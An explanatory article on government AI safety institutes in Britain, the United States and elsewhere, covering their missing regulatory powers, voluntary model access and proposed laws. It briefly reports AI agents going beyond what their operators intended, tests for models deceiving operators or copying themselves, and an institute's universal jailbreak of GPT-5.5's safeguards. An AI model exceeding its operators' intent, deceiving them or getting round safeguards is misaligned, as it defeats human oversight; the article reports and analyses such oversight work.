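# AI Safety Institutes: Government Evaluators Without Regulatory Power, and Their Consortiums

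## What a safety institute is and which powers it lacks

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests the most advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan followed in February 2024, and other governments have since set up similar bodies. Most institutes cannot license a model, fine its developer or stop its release. They test what developers agree to give them, and the developer or another part of government decides whether to act on the results.

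The two best-known institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name stems from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which, according to NIST's *Super intelligence*, directs the agency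 to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications. "Safety institute" is still a convenient name for all institutes of this kind.

Some institutes have a consortium of outside organizations that contribute expertise. NIST announced the best documented one in February 2024. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that more than 280 organizations eventually joined, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits, and state and local governments. Members sign research contracts with NIST and work on guidelines and measurement methods. Developers that give government testers access to unreleased models do so under separate, individual agreements with the institute.

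### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, for the first international summit on AI safety, similarly defined frontier models in their joint declaration as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. Because the definition is relative, a model can leave the frontier without changing, when better ones come out.

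An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or using a classifier, a second program that screens requests or answers. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm. Pre-deployment testing is any of this work done before the developer releases the model to the public.

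Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute first tested the model's capability by having it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step exercise that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and found that the model could complete it. It then tested the safeguards, and after six hours of expert red-teaming it had a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model.

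A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it, so a tester who confuses safeguards with capability will misjudge what the model can do. For this reason, developers often give the US institute versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

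### Five things a public body can do

A public body can respond to a potentially dangerous product in several ways. It can measure the danger by testing the product or gathering data on the harm it does. It can advise, through guidelines for manufacturers or recommendations to other agencies. It can compel information by demanding documents, testimony or the product itself. It can also set binding rules and punish whoever breaks them.

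Measuring and advising require skill and money but no special legal power, and universities and private firms do both. A body needs legal power to compel others to act, make rules or punish. Lawyers use the term "enforcement authority" for the legal power to compel information, order changes, block a product or impose a penalty.

A typical safety institute only measures and advises. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the US institute's official tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, helping to write guidelines, and assisting industry with voluntary standards. As part of the advisory work, NIST announced a set of key practices in autumn 2026 for handling incidents during training and evaluation, but no developer has to follow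 them. The institute also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which would be an unusual task for a regulator. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute.

According to Transformer, the British institute has more money and more influence in its own government, but it too lacks direct regulatory powers. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, and in autumn 2026 those agreements looked fragile. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports on a letter published in September, in which the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

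According to press reports the same month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. But access came back through conversations with Washington and the companies, and Narayan warned against assuming that any such outcome is permanent.

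The government's plans that autumn would not have changed this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

### A road-safety agency and an accident board

"Non-regulatory" is a loose label, because a body that writes no rules may still hold other powers or work alongside a regulator. Two older American bodies illustrate these differences.

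The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's car crash tests. The agency runs cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the results, shares them with the public and sets national safety standards. Because the same agency runs the tests and writes the rules, a worrying result can lead to a binding standard without the testers having to persuade an outside body. CAISSI has no in-house rule-maker, and by November 2026 it had also stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press found.

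The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents and serious accidents in other forms of transport, is closer to a safety institute. It cannot write rules or issue fines. *What Is the NTSB?*, a guide on the aviation site Aero Corner, attributes this to the board's separation from the agencies it may have to criticize. The board has about 400 employees and a budget of $145 million for fiscal 2026, while CAISSI receives $10 million a year.

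Yet the board has subpoena power, which CAISSI lacks. Under section 1113 of title 49 of the US Code (official text on GovInfo), it may hold hearings, administer oaths and subpoena witnesses and evidence. If someone refuses, the board can go to a federal district court, which can punish disobedience as contempt, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *§1113 Administrative*.

The board cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations, because Congress gave it power only to investigate and recommend. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them* reports that the board's acting chairman, Mark Rosenker, complained of waits of a decade or more, which the newspaper attributed to money, politics and the limits of technology. But the board can subpoena evidence, so an airline cannot decide which records investigators see. The British institute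 had no comparable way to insist on testing the final safeguards in the GPT-5.5 case, so its findings did not extend to the product that people actually used.

The comparison is imperfect because accident investigators start work after the harm, while a safety institute hopes to examine a product before its release. A power to demand unreleased models would therefore intrude more on a company's business than a power to demand accident records. Still, most safety institutes have neither the road agency's link to binding standards nor the accident board's power to demand evidence.

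Other parts of the same government may be able to block a model even where the institute cannot. In 2026 the Commerce Department, the US institute's parent, used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the institute seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision.

### The first institutes, and where they stand now

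*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the standard description of these bodies. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with three shared traits: they were technical government institutions, they had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI (as opposed to AI policy in general), and they had no regulatory powers. It divides their work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to each.

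The institutes were less alike in practice. When the study appeared in October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had detailed plans and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development itself, and it planned to use evaluations from its partners abroad.

Araujo and colleagues distinguish the EU AI Office from the safety institutes because it was also a regulator, with what they called a "much broader and stronger mandate" and existing enforcement mechanisms. Its powers, on the list of five, therefore went well beyond measuring and advising. The office nevertheless dates from the same period as the institutes and does much of the same work. It had a unit for AI safety, treated evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity and represented the EU in meetings of the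 institutes.

According to the study, bodies in Singapore and Canada might prove similar to the first wave, while France's evaluation centre seemed to belong to a new type more interested in innovation. The study also found little government involvement in a Chinese AI safety network.

They thought that government status had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. This is plausible, but the threat weakens when a law looks unlikely, which bears on whether voluntary testing can last. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI security expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so a company that refused CAISI would have had little to fear from that order.

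Araujo and colleagues called their account a "simplified snapshot", and it describes the situation in 2024. The British institute has since changed its name. In July 2026 the prime minister also broke up its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and responsibility for the institute moved to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

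| Founded | Current name | Parent | Legal basis | Power to compel | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, November 2023 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Government unit; voluntary agreements with developers | None | July 2026, Cabinet Office; October 2026, The Indian Express |
| US, November 2023 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Executive decision; voluntary agreements with developers | None | November 2026, NIST |
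| Japan, February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Set up under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | None | 2024, Araujo and colleagues |
| EU, early 2024 | AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | Yes | 2024, Araujo and colleagues |

Australia has joined the group since the study. Its AI Safety Institute signed a partnership with the British one in May 2026 to share research findings and information on frontier models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

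The American institute is the one that legislators have been trying hardest to change. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the institute into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills the committee cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of its sponsors was still rewriting the bill.

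The most far-reaching bill is Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the government access to certain models before release, and release would generally depend on carrying out the government's recommendations. But the bill assigns the job of reviewing the models to the National Security Agency, and CAISSI would not gain the power to demand a model.

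## The UK institute and the case for an evaluator that is not a regulator

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The prime minister and the technology secretary announced the taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, according to the institute's founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The taskforce tested advanced models and researched their safety, looked for uses of AI in the public sector, and tried to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute and left the rest of the work with the department. Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce and then the institute.

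The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described the launch as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing. It listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the partners, so one of the developers with models to test was a partner from the first day.

### What the founding paper promised

The department gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions.

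The institute would test whether an advanced system could help people commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, and whether it harmed society through bias, manipulation or damage to democracy. It would also test how well the system's safeguards held against a determined attacker, and whether the system had abilities that could let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

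The institute would also do basic research, because the department thought evaluations might have fundamental limits. One known problem was that testers can underestimate a system if they fail to draw out everything it can do. Finally, the institute would pass information between developers, governments, academics and the public. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies tell each other, and the department thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

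The department wrote in the paper that the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." The Institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The department explained that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to prove that its safeguards work. These limitations are also a reason for caution about licensing. If a test cannot establish that a model is safe, a licence that depends on the test may reassure people more than it should.

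Yet the department did not present the institute as a substitute for regulation. It wrote that better understanding of the risks would "inform our regulatory framework". It also expected companies to act where governments identified potential risks, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

### A narrower remit and more money

When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he said its work would not change. His department said at the same time that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle also created a criminal misuse team, which covered subjects including fraud and child sexual abuse.

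Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the new remit excluded bias so explicitly, and that it was unclear who would now deal with it. He had some reason to feel let down, because in 2023 the department had listed biased outputs among the AI Safety Institute's first priorities and had named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organizations whose work it would build on. The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways to reduce them.

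The institute's budget is large for a body of this kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts it at about £66 million a year and says the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. The two figures would be consistent if the £240 million covered between three and four years. An Associated Press report on WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts the American institute's allocation at about an eighth of the British one's annual budget.

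In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover nearly two years at the institute's current rate of spending. The same month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026).

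### The case for keeping tester and regulator apart

Four claims support an evaluator without regulatory powers. Developers will show more to a body that cannot punish them. A technical body can hire specialists and change its tests quickly. People will find its results more credible if it does not also make the rules. The evaluator can also start work before Parliament passes a law.

Companies may be more open with an evaluator that is not a regulator. A company that hands over an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, lets outsiders look for the model's worst faults. A regulator could use what it found to delay the product or fine the company, so the company would have a reason to share as little as the law allowed. The early history fits this argument, since in 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, although no law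 required it. In August 2026 Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said that only the United States also had it, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

But companies may also cooperate for fear of stronger enforcement later, as Araujo and colleagues thought. If so, they give the institute their models because another part of government might one day punish them. The British record cannot show whether this is right, because the institute has never had regulatory powers and there is no period when it did to compare with.

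The institute is also less separate from regulators than the argument requires. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute would share its findings with regulators where appropriate, so a worried developer would still have to consider whether a bad result might reach them. Companies also deal with regulators directly. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told Reuters that it regularly engages with OpenAI and Anthropic as their supervisor, and it has said that it is looking into both after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. This engagement falls short of handing over an unreleased model, but it suggests that companies still cooperate to some extent with regulators that can punish them.

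The institute has hired technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut, according to Mint. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits it with attracting top technical talent to government for less than the private sector pays.

Existing regulators are in a weaker position. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it. In February 2026, regulators warned Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that legal powers alone would not be enough to deal with AI's harms.

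All of this is good evidence for a well-funded specialist body, but much weaker evidence that the body should lack powers, because nothing in it suggests that the specialists would have avoided a regulator with the same budget and access to models. Narayan's own historical comparison supports giving the body powers. In his October speech, he recalled that Parliament's laws to protect child workers achieved little until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The inspectors supplied the expertise that the state had lacked, and they also had laws to enforce.

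The institute can change direction quickly. The founding paper left it free to adjust its activities within its mission, and creating the criminal misuse team required no legislation. But the same freedom let a minister remove bias from the remit by announcement. A statute could have fixed the institute's duties and required him to go back to Parliament to change them.

**Credibility.** Mint points out that the institute has no commercial conflicts of interest and is based in London, away from Silicon Valley's financial and ideological bubble. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that it belongs to neither AI superpower, which would help it act as an honest broker in technical disputes. These are real advantages, but a British regulator would have them too.

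The argument for separation has to be narrower. A regulator that has approved a model has a reason to overlook faults that appear later, while one that wants more powers has a reason to find danger. A tester with neither motive is easier to believe. A tester can also make mistakes. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister's written statement to Parliament, described incidents that summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. The institute had reported some of them, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. If a regulator reported such an incident in its own tests, it would have to investigate itself.

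Still, the institute is only partly separate from the people who make rules. It is part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of the government that decides whether to legislate. It is independent of developers' commercial interests, but ministers set its budget and remit.

The argument with the best evidence is that an evaluator without regulatory power can start early. The institute has been at work since November 2023, and Britain still has no general law on frontier AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Nobody in government would have been looking for these if testing had to wait for an act of Parliament.

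The danger is that a temporary arrangement lasts because it works tolerably well. A respected voluntary institute might make a law look less urgent. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer who had served in the previous government opposed a single AI regulator and cited the institute as something Britain was doing well (Parallel Parliament, 2026), though one speech proves little.

### What happens when a developer or a government says no

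An evaluator without powers needs other people's cooperation twice, once to get the model and again to have anything done about the result.

The institute began with only a loose promise of access to companies' models. In 2023 the companies had pledged access to the taskforce, and the department wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. Press reports in 2024 said that developers were slow to give the institute models before release. Access later improved, and by 2026 the institute had received early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company at first restricted because of its cyber capabilities. Ministers were by then describing such access as a national advantage.

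The White House request of September 2026 put that advantage in doubt. The Trump administration wanted to make sure that American models were secure before partners received them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That concern had little to do with whether the institute could punish anyone. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, after Mythos 5.1. The British government replied that the institute was still working closely with Washington and both companies.

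The institute regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a report in the Telegraph. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* adds that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The reversal was a diplomatic success, but the institute had needed help from a minister and the king to regain access it used to receive routinely.

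A legal power to demand access to models would help most against a company that was merely reluctant, and much less against a foreign government that opposed the testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models among the main gaps in British safeguards. But the committee also notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company that Washington had told not to allow the testing would then have to disobey one government or stay out of the British market.

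Dependence on AI companies could also affect what the institute says. It needs access to new models from companies whose earlier models it has criticized, and it recruits from those companies. The department planned from the start to bring in industry staff on secondment. A Mint columnist writes that employees work under strict non-disclosure agreements and voice concerns about new systems privately.

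Some evidence counts against the suspicion. The institute's successful attack on the safeguards of GPT-5.5 was unflattering for OpenAI. In November 2026 its directors sent the prime minister a letter, which the institute published (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to Reuters, they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

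However, it is easier to warn about the whole field than about one company's product in the week before it launches. Outsiders can judge the findings that the institute publishes, but they have no good way to tell whether it softened or withheld others.

Finally, no finding obliges anyone to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Narayan left that judgment with developers in his October speech, when he told them that they should not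 release a system if they could not adequately control the risks.

The directors' letter is the best example so far of how much influence the institute can have without legal force. The directors believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

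The letter was probably not the only cause. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took both the letter and a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but the measures he announced placed no new duty on them.

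### Working with outsiders without a consortium

The British institute deals with outsiders case by case. It has no equivalent of NIST's consortium, which has a membership list and a standard research contract. The founding paper set out plans to work with private firms that carry out research and evaluations, form partnerships with universities and civil society groups, and convene panels of experts to advise on tests. The department wanted the institute to support private evaluators, not compete with them. The institute also offers research grants.

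The institute may have its widest influence on outsiders through Inspect, its open-source framework for evaluations, which anyone can use and adapt without joining anything. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They would like it to become the standard tool for public bodies, charities, testing firms and developers. New firms could then start more cheaply, and the institute would continue to influence how the whole field measures models. A consortium on measurement has a similar aim, but a shared tool can spread without negotiation among members.

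A small industry has formed around the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and the firms Apollo Research and Faculty AI. They put the wider assurance sector, which checks AI systems for other organizations, at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. The government has set up an £11 million fund to support new assurance technology and estimates that, with the right help, the sector could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That forecast deserves some scepticism because it assumes such rapid growth.

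Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which approves certifiers and laboratories, could then certify the firms that meet them. They admit this would go beyond the institute's current remit. It would also blur the founding paper's distinction between evaluating and regulating, because a testing firm that wanted government work would have to meet standards the institute had helped write.

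They propose a joint research agenda with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. It could cover verification, meaning ways to check what developers are doing, and technology to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The institute would help choose priorities and lend its technical teams. But they warn against the institute becoming a research funder, since its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it could easily overstretch them.

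### Proposals for a law

Labour came to power with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of frontier models, and people expected a bill. Evidence to a parliamentary committee, published by UK Parliament, described delays to the consultation and a bill too narrow to cover recent systems such as ChatGPT. The government said it was targeting "tomorrow's models, not today's". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the bill had still not appeared by September 2026, under either Keir Starmer or Burnham.

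The incidents of that summer revived the subject. In August Narayan said that the government would look at mandatory testing before release if regulation seemed likely to help, though he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. Figueiredo (2026) reports, in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute. An act might protect only the institute's existence and remit, which would not change its relations with developers, or it might also give the institute the right to demand models, which would.

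The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, went further the same month. It called for an AI bill and a single, independent statutory oversight body. The body would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions, according to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The bill would put heavier duties on higher-risk systems and ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques. Every company in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights.

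The committee complained that developers currently deal with the institute voluntarily, and that no regulator can test a model before release or prevent the release of a dangerous one. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the committee also insisted that neither the bill nor the regulator should compromise AI's economic potential.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around human authorities. It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help build such a system. Parliament scheduled the second reading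 for 13 November 2026. Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one lacked government backing.

In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The closest bill to doing so was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which the government was considering using to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

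The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the most detailed plan on 18 November. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The institute would supply the technical evidence. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the requirements.

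This plan keeps most of the advantages claimed for separating the evaluator from the regulator. The institute could keep hiring specialists and revising its tests, and it would still have no power to punish anyone. Developers might be less candid with it, though, because a bad result could now lead directly to a ban. The committee evidently thinks that risk worth taking, and after September 2026 it is hard to argue that the voluntary arrangement guarantees access. At the end of November Burnham named independent checks on developers as one of his four guardrails for AI, but he presented them as a subject for international agreement, and the government had not committed to the committee's bill.

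## The US institute inside NIST

The British government used a policy paper to separate its institute from regulators, while the American government did so by placing its institute inside NIST. NIST runs laboratories, writes technical guidance and has almost no power over private companies, so an institute inside it starts with the same limits.

### What NIST may do by law

The National Institute of Standards and Technology Act makes NIST responsible for the country's measurement standards and for helping industry and other agencies measure things reliably. Congress extended this work to AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which added section 22A to the NIST Act. Section 22A directs the agency to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. NIST released the framework in January 2023, ten months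 before the government announced the institute.

Neither act lets NIST license a model, require a developer to hand one over, or fine a company that ignores the guidance. A NIST standard binds people only when someone with authority over them adopts it. In 2017, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use NIST's cybersecurity framework, while private firms remained free to ignore it. A regulator can also put a NIST standard into a rule, and a government buyer can put one into a contract.

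Government contracts may be the quickest way for the institute's evaluations to affect AI developers. NIST lists a memorandum of understanding between the institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support evaluations of AI during procurement. A developer that did badly in such an evaluation could lose a large customer even if it had broken no rule.

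NIST can subpoena evidence when it investigates why a building failed, much as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a plane crash. Congress gave NIST this power in the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center, but NIST still cannot change a building code. Congress could likewise let NIST demand evidence about AI models without making it a regulator, but has not done so.

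The government had good reasons to choose NIST. When it announced the institute and its consortium, NIST (2023) stressed its long record of working with companies and its history in measurement and standards. Jacob Taylor, an adviser at the agency, described its job as helping industry understand and manage the risks of AI products. Companies used to working with NIST had less reason to fear it, an advantage also claimed for the British institute. NIST also had staff with relevant experience, including Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the risk framework and became the institute's first chief technology officer, according to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO*.

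The friendly relationship has a drawback. NIST describes its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness, in standard wording that MITRE, a non-profit research organization, reprinted when the two became partners. A tester with that mission has some reason to hesitate before publishing a result that would hurt an American company's sales.

### How Executive Order 14110 divided the work

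President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the institute two days later at the British summit. The order made the department responsible for both voluntary and compulsory measures, which different offices handled.

NIST was assigned the voluntary measures. It had to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework, guidance on watermarking and authenticating content, and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. It also had to help create environments for testing AI systems.

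The compulsory work relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under Section 4.2 of the order, the Secretary of Commerce had to use the act to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to report on their training runs, how they protected model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set a different threshold, this requirement generally covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

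The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the department's export controls, handled this reporting. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

The order connected the two offices through one requirement, that developers report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. NIST could define a good test, but only the bureau could demand the results. NIST documents usually acquire legal force in this way, and this arrangement lasted a little over a year.

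Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. That ended the requirement that companies share safety data with the government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up as part of NIST's response to the order and could keep it, though news reports often say the order itself created the institute. The risk framework survived because it rested on the 2020 act. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the institute in 2024 also stayed in place.

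The voluntary arrangements therefore outlasted the compulsory reporting duty. This is little evidence about which kind generally lasts longer, because Congress had never passed the duty into law and the president could revoke it alone. An act of Congress would have been much harder to undo.

### The mandate under Trump

The revocation took away much of the institute's original programme. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House in February 2024 after helping lead the work on Biden's order. She had said her first priority would be the tasks the order gave NIST. After January 2025 the institute waited more than four months to learn what the new administration wanted from it. It had no part in that winter's AI summit in Paris. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release under which the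 institute would change its name but keep largely the same responsibilities.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety". He complained that censorship and regulation had for too long been used "under the guise of national security". A week earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had told an awards ceremony that people wanted a place where someone had checked a model, and added, "we're not going to regulate it", though the institute had never had the power to regulate.

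Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp ideological break. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute kept its core mission under a new name. The official texts partly support both views.

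| Subject | Announcement of November 2023 | Mission since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safe and trustworthy AI, with attention to privacy and affected communities | A single point of contact for industry, and secure commercial systems |
| Guidance | Evaluation, red-teaming, generative AI, watermarking | Security guidelines and help with voluntary standards |
| Testing | Capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts | Capabilities that may threaten national security, especially cyber, biological and chemical ones |
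| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Assessment of adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors |
| Other countries | Shared practices and aligned tests with allies | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and American dominance of standards |

The center kept its testing, guidance and voluntary cooperation with developers. NIST (2025) confirmed that it also remained part of the agency. The range of harms it covers narrowed, much as in Britain, where the government removed bias from its institute's remit.

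The largest additions concern other countries. The center now assesses foreign adversaries' models, and this work is prominent in its publications. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and the center had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. Cooperation with allies has continued despite the new language about foreign regulation, and NIST's news pages include a joint exercise with the British institute.

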